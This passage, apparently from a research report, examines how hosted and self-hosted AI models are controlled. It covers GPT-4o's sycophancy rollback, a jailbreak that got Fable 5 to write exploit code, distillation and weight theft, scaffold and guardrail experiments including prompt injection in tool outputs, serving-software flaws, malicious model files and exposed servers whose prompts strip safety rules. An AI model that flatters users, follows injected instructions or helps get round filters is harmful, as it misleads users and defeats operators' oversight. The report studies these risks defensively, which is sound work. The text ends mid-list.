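OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old model by Tuesday morning and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

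The first fix came about two days after the full release, and the complete reversal came about four days after the release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the changes.

Most of the delay was in noticing the problem. OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Central control also let one bad update reach so many people within two days.

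### Suspending and patching Fable 5

Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had to suspend it and Mythos 5 for all users, a much blunter control than filtering. Amazon researchers had got past the filters and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

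Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor because weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is sensible. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to propose a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would get the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

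The suspension shows how completely a host can withdraw a model. It also shows that how precisely a host can target a control depends on what it knows about its customers. If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans.

### Requests without a purpose

A host reads the request but usually can't tell why someone sent it. Suppose a customer asks for a program that exploits a known flaw in a hospital's appointment system. The hospital may have hired her to test its defences, or she may be planning to extort it. Her request could be worded the same way in either case, and she could lie about having been hired.

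Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing a known bug. Its "high-risk dual use" group includes much of a professional tester's daily work. Anthropic accepts that the legitimate and criminal cases in this group differ only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It blocks the whole group on Fable 5 until it has better ways to recognise trustworthy customers. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This caution hinders defenders, and some of them will turn to a less restricted model.

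### Logs and privacy terms

A host needs records of requests to catch misuse that shows up only across many of them, but many businesses pay for "zero data retention" terms, which forbid the host from keeping them. Law firms and hospitals, for example, have good reasons to want these terms.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic to be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Customers objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement in less than three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

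OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without keeping the text of requests. Its Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If it works, a host could close a suspicious account without reading the conversations. Staff would then have less evidence for telling a false alarm from an attack, and a customer who appealed would have trouble showing what went wrong.

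### Fine-tuning through the endpoint

The UK AI Security Institute says some kinds of access, including fine-tuning services, may create weaknesses that are hard to fix, but it gives no measurements. The tampering experiments on downloaded weights are a reason for concern because a fine-tuning service performs the same operation. Inspecting the customer's training data won't catch every problem, since harmless data can also make a model refuse less often.

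The host's filters stay in place after fine-tuning, which is an advantage over a downloaded model. Probes may be an exception, because a probe reads the activations of one particular model and fine-tuning changes them. Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8 before its public contest. A host would probably need to retest its probe on each customer's fine-tuned version, or rely on the separate filter model.

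### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't get a model's weights can still train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. They send the endpoint a large number of questions, save the replies, and fine-tune their own model on the pairs. The result is usually an imperfect copy, but they hold its weights and can run it without a host's filter.

This need not cost much. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $5,000. Anthropic has published no figure with Fable 5 for how much of a frontier model's ability that many answers would transfer.

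Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude in this way. Fable 5 has a filter for them that sends suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so the copier learns from a weaker model. These attempts are hard to detect because each question may be ordinary, and a copier can spread the questions over many accounts.

Filters on dangerous subjects help a little against copying, since the copier can't collect answers that the host blocked. But the copy may still gain general skill in programming or biology, and its owner can then fine-tune it on dangerous tasks.

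### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model escapes every control in this section, as if the developer had published the file. A stolen model may even be more dangerous than one meant for publication, because a developer that relies on hosted filters has less reason to remove hazardous material from the training data. OpenAI did remove such material for gpt-oss, whose weights it planned to publish. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5 would have Mythos 5. On a test of how far models get in building software attacks, Mythos 5 without filters reached 78% of the milestones, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8, the model that usually takes over when Fable 5's filters are triggered.

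### One model on several clouds

Anthropic sells Fable 5 through its own services and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company says its data and access policies for such models apply wherever customers use them, but that system prompts and filter settings vary between services. It also says the switch to Opus 4.8 happens on "most interfaces". When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it came back on Anthropic's own services before the three cloud platforms.

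Results can differ between one company's services. In Anthropic's tests on single harmful requests, Fable 5 gave an unsafe response 3.06% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 1.49% of the time on the Claude website, where Anthropic adds its own prompt. It also refused more harmless requests on the website, 0.49% against 0.01% through the API. A company that builds on the API and writes no safety instructions would start from the 3.06% rate. Anthropic describes these results as a snapshot from early June 2026, because it updates prompts and filters on a different schedule from the models.

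## Experiments that put the same model in different systems

A company that builds a product on a model usually adds its own software, such as instructions, tools, or a program that splits a job among several calls to the model. But its evidence about safety often comes from the developer's tests of the model alone. Whether those results still apply to the finished product depends partly on what "safety" means.

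### Whether safety is a property of a model

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), a newsletter essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against relying on model tests. They argue that harm depends on context the model doesn't have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline is malicious only if the attachment is. The model writes the email without seeing the attachment, so a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, because most of what a terrorist would need to ask is about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist could likewise have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add misleading context afterwards.

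They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think a host can detect misuse from hundreds of an account's requests much more easily than a model can from one request.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they accept a few exceptions. They say a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because those are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented.

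Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. The reply is strongest for dangerous capabilities, because they are in the weights, which every system using the model shares. A model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software can do so in a chatbot, in a programming tool or on a criminal's laptop. The tampering experiments support this. Removing a model's refusals left its knowledge almost intact, while models trained without material on hazardous biology lacked that knowledge until someone supplied it.

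These positions are largely compatible. A model's capabilities depend mostly on its weights, but whether an answer causes harm depends on who asked for it and what they do next. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to measure what attackers could achieve with the best models, as an early warning.

Flattery, bias and refusals are harder to attribute to the model or the surrounding software alone, because training puts these tendencies in the weights but the software may change how often they appear.

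### Six models in three scaffolds

A scaffold is software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which he revised in October, compared six models used directly with the same models in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and using tools, in this case a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt. It used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs.
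- **Critic.** A second call to the same model checks the draft answer for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content. The model can then revise its answer once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls (the "workers") answer those, and a final call combines the answers.

He used four sets of test questions. The bias test, BBQ, has 800 questions about short passages that can prompt a stereotyped answer. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A refusal test mixes 375 harmless prompts with 125 unsafe ones, and a response counts as safe if it answers a harmless prompt or refuses an unsafe one. The last test measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using 500 questions on which the user has signalled an opinion.

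That makes 2,617 questions. Putting each to six models in four ways gave 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112 after removing faulty records. He registered in advance his main hypotheses and a rule that a change of less than 2 percentage points either way would count as practically no change.

| Model | Safe responses, direct use | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce | Change with map-reduce, sycophancy only |
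|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

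(Changes are in percentage points. Gemini's overall score looks high partly because it leaves out sycophancy, the hardest of the four tests. An older Gemini model had answered those questions by mistake.)

On average, ReAct and the critic made practically no difference by Gringras's rule. Map-reduce cut the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe response per 14 questions.

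The four test scores did not all change in the same direction, though. Map-reduce cut the truthfulness score from 83.5% to 64.2% but raised the refusal score by 8.4 points. Harmless prompts outnumber unsafe ones three to one in the refusal test, so a model can raise its score by refusing fewer prompts of both kinds. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless prompts, but Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe ones, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. Llama 4's drop fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a worker that receives only one piece of a harmful request may be unable to detect the harm, but Gringras did not test that explanation.

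The critic's small average effect also hides opposite results. The critic raised truthfulness by 4.1 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the critic's instructions affects accuracy on the bias test. Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and varied how sternly the prompts told the model to look for bias. With mild prompts, accuracy changed by no more than 4 points in any model. With the sternest prompts, it fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. When the passage gave the answer, the models said 31.6% of the time that nobody could tell, up from 9.4%. A product team could therefore lower a model's accuracy through the wording of a prompt that users never see.

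### Why question format confounds the result

Most of these test questions are multiple choice, and map-reduce loses the answer choices during processing. An invented example in the style of the bias test has a passage about a grandmother and her grandson in a phone shop, followed by the question "Who couldn't work the phone?" The options are the grandmother, the grandson and "cannot be determined", which is correct because the passage doesn't include that information.

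When the model is used directly, its prompt includes all three options. Under map-reduce, it might write the sub-question "Who had trouble with the phone?" and pass only that to a worker. The worker doesn't get the option "cannot be determined", and may not get the passage either, so it may well guess the grandmother. The final call includes the original question, but it also includes a worker's confident wrong answer.

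Gringras checked the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs. He found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in at most five of the prompts sent to any one worker position. He then used 200 bias and truthfulness questions to test a version that gave every worker the options.

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
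|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Opus gave 32 fewer safe answers under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 29 of them (91%). Most of Opus's loss on these questions was therefore probably a side effect of the test format, rather than a sign that splitting up the task had made the model more biased or less truthful. The test format explains much less of GPT-5.2's loss and none of Llama's. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of restoring them.

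A small check with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building scaffolds, supports the same conclusion. LangChain's version of map-reduce lets the workers see the original question. On 50 bias questions, it lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28.

Question format also changes scores, even without task-splitting. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The bias score rose from 94.3% with multiple choice to 99.2% with open questions, and the sycophancy score rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. The top model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 to Opus. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers while another AI model graded the open ones, so some of the gap may come from the grading.

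The 7.3-point drop is a poor forecast for a customer-service tool that answers open questions, because there are no answer options for a scaffold to omit. It is a better forecast for a tool that sorts insurance claims into fixed categories, since a carelessly written scaffold could omit the categories in the same way.

### Small averages and large individual shifts

On sycophancy, map-reduce raised the average by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across the five models, regardless of direction, was 8.9 points. With about 500 questions per model, chance alone would rarely produce a shift of more than about 6 points, so the shifts in Opus and Llama 4 are very unlikely to be noise.

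The two models ended up with similar results, and the gap between the best and worst of the five shrank from 38 points to 16. The scaffold seems to have replaced some of each model's behavior with shared behavior.

Gringras found one possible reason, which is that Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for Llama. When Opus did this, it resisted flattery in 18.7% of cases, against 46.0% when it didn't. He found this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions that lead Opus to do this may be harder. He also didn't try restoring the options on the sycophancy test, so format may explain some of these shifts.

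The averages are useful to someone making a rule for all scaffolds. They give little support to the claim that wrapping a model in software generally makes it less safe, at least for simple scaffolds that show the model the whole question. They are nearly useless to a company that has chosen Opus and is building a map-reduce pipeline, because it needs the result for that combination, which a developer's published score for the bare model won't provide.

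Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in results, against 15.1% for the choice of test. Some tests are much harder than others, which produces a lot of variation but gives a buyer no information about risk. The scaffold's share can also understate its effect on individual models, because shifts in opposite directions, like those of Opus and Llama, largely cancel out.

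These results call for caution, partly because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points. The scaffolds were basic, with no web search or outside documents, and the study didn't measure help with weapons or hacking. The exact figures apply to models from February 2026, which their developers have mostly replaced, but the advice to test each combination separately doesn't depend on those figures.

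### Instructions compared with guardrails

None of Gringras's scaffolds could do anything outside the conversation. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents that could call simulated tools to look up orders, send emails or book meetings. In 182 of the 580 scenarios, the team made the tools misbehave, such as by returning an error, incomplete data or text with hidden malicious instructions. An agent passed only if both its final answer and its sequence of tool calls were correct.

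The team compared two ways to make the agents more reliable: adding safety instructions to the system prompt, and adding guardrails that inspect each tool call before it runs. They check whether the call's details are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary step and whether the call is relevant. For example, if an agent tries to book a meeting without first looking for clashes, the guardrails send the call back with an explanation. After two failed retries, they block it and alert a person.

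| Model | Gain from instructions (points) | Gain from guardrails (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |

Guardrails did better than instructions for all six models in the study, including the two not shown here. The stronger models gained almost nothing from instructions, perhaps because they already behaved as the instructions asked. With guardrails, Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed. This was a net gain of 28 scenarios, but 121 of the original failures remained.

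The size of the guardrails' advantage is less certain than its direction. Naik and colleagues designed the guardrails after seeing how agents failed on this benchmark, so they may work less well elsewhere. The guardrails also gave agents extra attempts, which the instructions did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guardrails and scored the results, so the guardrails may have steered agents towards answers that the same model would score highly, although people agreed with its scores in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a skipped step, rather than attempts to do harm.

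The same study partly supports the view that safety is a property of the model. The team ran every model in three commercial frameworks, one of them made by Vectara, where most of the team works. Each model's overall score varied by less than 4 points between frameworks, and its typical mistakes stayed much the same. In all three, GPT-5.2 Pro's mistakes were mostly leaving out necessary tool calls, while DeepSeek more often picked the wrong tool or repeated a call.

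This fits Gringras's results better than it first appears, because all three frameworks gave the model the same instructions, tools and request, while his map-reduce scaffold changed what the model could read. A bare-model result is probably a better guide when the software passes the whole task to the model than when it splits or rewrites the task.

### Bare models and filtered systems in AILuminate

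Buyers who can't run their own experiments need published results that state what was tested. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, provides these through its AILuminate benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. The official test gives each product 12,000 unpublished prompts and uses other AI models to count the responses that break the benchmark's rules.

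The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results separately for "bare models" and "AI systems". Bare models are standalone models with nothing filtering the prompts or responses, while AI systems may combine one or more models with filters and other moderation. One model can appear in both lists, and MLCommons advises readers to use the grade for the configuration they run.

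Grades depend on how often a product breaks the rules compared with a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Fair" means up to 3 times as many.

In the two direct comparisons in the English results, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each got Fair through Mistral's API and Good with an output filter. The MLCommons grades therefore show that a filter can improve the result for the same model, but not by how much. The same change in grade could come from a drop from 1.6 to 1.4 times the reference or from 2.9 to 0.6 times.

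A system can get a good grade without filters. Gemma 2 9B, a small downloadable model from Google, got a grade of Very Good in English, while GPT-4o got Good through OpenAI's API. The test gives no credit for usefulness, so a product that refused every request would do extremely well.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a model behind an endpoint is bare. The English edition labels the unfiltered Mistral results "API", a category that can include a host's own safety measures. It also labels Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct "API", but the French edition lists that model as bare. If Mistral's API already had some protection, the comparison measures the effect of adding more.

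MLCommons still describes the safety test as version 1.0, although the release that added French in February 2025 was numbered 1.1. The named grades are mostly for models from 2024, so they are more useful as evidence about filters than as a buying guide. The test covers only one prompt and one response, so it can't detect the problems that Naik and colleagues found in longer tasks. MLCommons is developing a separate standard for agents.

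MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft companion test, repeats the exercise with jailbreaks. Of 39 products, 35 got a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use, six of them by two grades. None got better than Good, a grade this test allows even if almost 23% of a product's responses break the rules. MLCommons withheld the products' names, so a buyer can't tell whether the four that kept their grades had filters or were bare models.

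## Security findings on containers and self-hosted servers

AILuminate grades a product's output, so a product can earn a good grade while running on a server that an attacker could take over. The provider of a hosted endpoint secures the servers for all its customers. Customers who run a container or a model file have to do much of that work themselves, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many of them don't do it.

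### What a container adds, and what isolation protects

A container supplies the serving program, default settings, and exact ("pinned") versions of the libraries the program needs. A company that starts an NVIDIA NIM container gets a private endpoint on its own network.

A container can also include filters, but it may not. NVIDIA presents its filtering toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, as something customers build into their own applications. A customer who installs only the container may therefore have no safeguard except the model's trained refusals.

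Simkin and colleagues write that a NIM's isolation "shields the model from external interference". Programs in a container normally see only their own files and processes, though they share the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. This separation stops the libraries of the invented model Alder from clashing with those of an accounting program. If Alder's server crashes or runs malicious code, the separation should also limit the damage to the container and any folders and network connections that the customer has opened to it.

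Isolation doesn't protect the model from the customer, because whoever administers the machine can normally still replace the weights or remove a filter. NVIDIA advertises this control as a benefit, telling customers they are "in control of the model and its execution environment".

It also gives limited protection against outsiders, because a model server must accept requests over a network. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source program for serving models. An attacker with no login could have taken over the server, stolen the model, read users' data and changed the model's answers. Wiz had also reported two other NVIDIA flaws that let code escape from a container.

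NVIDIA's claim is true of software conflicts and some faults, but it is too broad as a claim about safety. A container mostly protects the rest of the machine from the model's software.

### Signing, component lists and updates

Signing is one of the controls that only make sense once a supplier ships a package. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the package and signs it with a secret key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the package since, the check fails.

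NVIDIA signs every container image in its catalogue and urges customers to verify the signatures before deployment. Its page on securing NIM says that "each model" has a signature, but the instructions further down the page mention signatures for only "a growing set of models". The weights can arrive separately from the container, so a customer who has verified the container still doesn't know whether someone altered the weights.

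Each NIM also has a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the libraries inside it. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, a customer can search these lists instead of opening every container. Vulnerability scanners automatically compare a container's contents against databases of known flaws.

NVIDIA scans containers during development, before publication and afterwards. Its policy is not to publish containers with critical or high-severity flaws, but if a flaw is very new or has no fix, NVIDIA can document it and publish anyway. The document explains whether the flaw matters in that container, since a scanner may flag a library function that the container never uses. A published container can therefore have known serious flaws, so a careful customer would read the documented exceptions.

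A drawback of pinning is that a library stays at the same version until someone replaces it. NVIDIA updates some NIM versions monthly with new features and security fixes, and gives others only security and bug fixes. Customers have to subscribe to the notices, download the new container and restart their service. NVIDIA also allows customers to run NIMs on networks cut off from the internet, but they then have to transfer each update to that network themselves.

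### Flaws in serving software

Wiz reported the Triton flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on 4 August, 81 days later. Wiz published its findings the same day, so every customer who hadn't updated was then exposed to publicly known flaws.

One mistake can affect several programs because their developers copy code from one another. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, traces a single unsafe way of receiving data through software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. The flaw let an attacker who could reach the right network connection run code on the server. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM, another widely used serving program.

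Meta fixed its version in October 2024. vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM followed in May 2025, and Modular's Max Server in June. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve had none. A component list might not have helped customers find this flaw, because such lists name libraries, and the developers had copied the code into their own files.

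Serious flaws kept appearing in late 2026:

- **vLLM.** Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reported on 26 October that an attacker without a login could exhaust a server's memory. The flaw affected versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x.
- **LMCache.** That month, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) described a flaw in this add-on to vLLM that had no fix. It was dangerous only if the operator had made one of the program's servers reachable from other machines.
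- **llama.cpp.** This program runs models on ordinary computers as well as servers. Its developers released a fix on 24 November for a flaw that could let attackers run code, and a security company disclosed the flaw two days later, according to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*. The flaw was in an optional component that spreads a model over several machines.

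Wiz and Oligo sell security products, and their reports show what attackers could do with these flaws, not that anyone had used them against customers. But the problem is broader than a few programs. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects and found that the remotely exploitable ones affected 63,243 public deployments.

The LMCache and llama.cpp cases also show why default settings matter. A customer who is late with an update is much less exposed if the risky component is off or accepts connections only from the same machine. No update existed for LMCache, so keeping its server off the network was the main protection.

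### Malicious model files

Loading a model can also be dangerous, depending on the file format. A file in Python's pickle format contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object. Those instructions can run almost any command, so opening an infected model may expose a customer's passwords before the model is used.

The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights. It can't store the architecture or the state of unfinished training (*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, 2024), which is one reason developers keep using less safe formats. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered only pickle. Many of the other repositories with pickle files also had a safetensors copy, so users could avoid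 the risk by choosing that file.

A loader can also refuse any command that isn't on an approved list. The machine-learning toolkit PyTorch has such a loader, but it couldn't open at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked. Some libraries turn the protection off so their models will load. This is bad for users, who may never learn that the library has done it.

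Most scanners search a file for suspicious commands without running it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield, which runs each model in a restricted environment and monitors what it does to the computer. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 105,000 of them on Hugging Face. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in every 2,600 models on that site. At the same rate, the 40,000 models on the other two sites would have included about 16, so the absence of any is unlikely to be chance. Attackers probably prefer the site with the most users.

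Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was listed as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its file was 10.2 kB. It had 108 downloads in three days, though some may have been automated, and a download doesn't prove that anyone loaded the file. None of Hugging Face's scanners caught it. By 19 August the pair had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real-world malware.

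They also compared ModelShield with existing scanners, using both their own finds and the set of test files that Kellas and colleagues had assembled.

| Scanner | Caught, of the 41 found on Hugging Face | Caught, of 84 malicious test files | False alarms, of 252 harmless test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
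| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

The 41 out of 41 in the last row was guaranteed, because ModelShield selected those models. The test files are a fairer comparison, and ModelShield missed 37 of them. Most of those were harmless demonstrations, including 16 that only printed text. But it also missed files that needed Windows or software that wasn't installed, and a real attack could have the same requirements.

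In a further check on 10,000 models, the older scanners together flagged 565, of which only 8 were malicious. A company that relied on the older scanners would have had to review about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. ModelShield had missed 3 of the 8, so its total of 41 is probably too low.

A container reduces the damage if a malicious file is loaded. Its code can steal little if the container holds no company data, and can't send anything out if the container has no internet access. Many useful deployments need company data, internet access or both, so a container doesn't replace scanning files or using a safer file format.

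### Counting exposed servers

Self-hosted servers often belong on a private network, but some owners leave them open to the internet by mistake. Hou, Han and colleagues searched for these exposed servers in FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet-connected services (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports the results of repeated scans by SentinelOne and Censys researchers for Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN, and *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports one by Rapid7.

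| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOFA search | 20 April 2025 | Services running any of 15 programs, including chat interfaces and programming notebooks | 320,102, of which 155,423 were Ollama |
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days of scans, published January 2026 | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Mysterium VPN | Published September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
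| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

These totals don't show that exposure fell. SentinelOne's total accumulated over many months, while Rapid7 scanned on one day. SentinelOne saw 36% of its hosts only once, and about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. Many were on home or telecom networks, where addresses can change, so SentinelOne may have counted some machines more than once. The FOFA total counts services rather than machines, and 6,206 of those services shared one domain name and two internet addresses.

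Censys (2026) found that exposed AI infrastructure grew 63% in nine months, which is the best evidence on the trend. That category is broader than model servers, so the growth rate for Ollama alone could be quite different.

An exposed server may still require a login. Hou and colleagues sent requests without a login to a sample of servers running each program. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) answered at least one type of request, and 220 would generate text. Only 10 of 362 vLLM servers answered. Mysterium VPN found a basic login on 2% of the endpoints it studied.

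After installation, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, according to SentinelOne and to Ollama's documentation as Cornelißen reports it. Hou and colleagues say instead that the program is public unless the owner changes it, and they attribute the Ollama exposure partly to this default. Ollama doesn't require a login, so an owner who changes one network setting to reach it from another room or office may open it to everyone. A safer default would require a password as soon as the server accepts outside connections.

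Rapid7 read the lists of models on the 7,675 servers it found and saw signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%), such as models with names that outsiders use as markers. This method misses anyone who only used the models already there. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request came within five hours, and 426,832 requests followed over four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was running, and 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate anything. Decoys like these also appear in other people's scans, which is another reason to treat the totals as rough.

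An exposed server can also weaken the controls on a hosted endpoint. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests to models hosted elsewhere and holds the owner's account keys. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) reports that Wiz scanned about 3,000 public LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6% accepted a default password or needed none. A stranger can use one of these gateways to reach the hosted model through the owner's account. The host has checked the owner's identity but does not know who is sending the requests.

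### Secure packages and harmful models

Security checks on a container cover the software and where it came from, but none of them tests what the model will say. If someone fine-tuned Alder to answer requests for instructions on making toxic gas, saved it in the safetensors format and put it in a fully patched container, the signature would be valid, the component list would be complete and the scanners would find nothing. ModelShield wouldn't flag it either, because the model does nothing unusual to the computer.

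NVIDIA's model audit has a similar limit. The company checks the code that runs a model and the way the model is stored for known backdoors and vulnerabilities. It aims to deliver models as their authors intended. If an author trained a model to write faulty code whenever a prompt names a certain company, that behavior is in the weights, and a review of the surrounding code probably won't find it.

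SentinelOne found at least 201 Ollama hosts whose system prompts included instructions to drop the model's safety rules. Patching those servers would protect their owners from intruders but would not make the models less likely to help with a crime. SentinelOne also reports that 48% of hosts advertised support for calling tools. The models on these hosts could call tools, but the owners may not have connected any. Where they had, a stranger's prompt might trigger real actions.

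The safety of a model's answers also depends on the security of its server. Even if a model passed every behavioural test, an attacker who takes over its server can replace its answers with dangerous ones, as the Triton flaws would have allowed. An assessor therefore needs evidence about both the package and the model.

### Encrypted weights on the customer's hardware

A bank may refuse to send its data to an outside endpoint, while Alder's developer refuses to hand over readable weights. The developer can instead ship encrypted weights that run only inside a protected area of the bank's processors, an approach called confidential computing. It works roughly like this:

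1. The developer sends the encrypted weights with a serving program and a filter.
2. The bank's machine loads the program and filter into the protected area. The hardware is designed to stop even the machine's administrator from reading the memory there.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key built into the chip.
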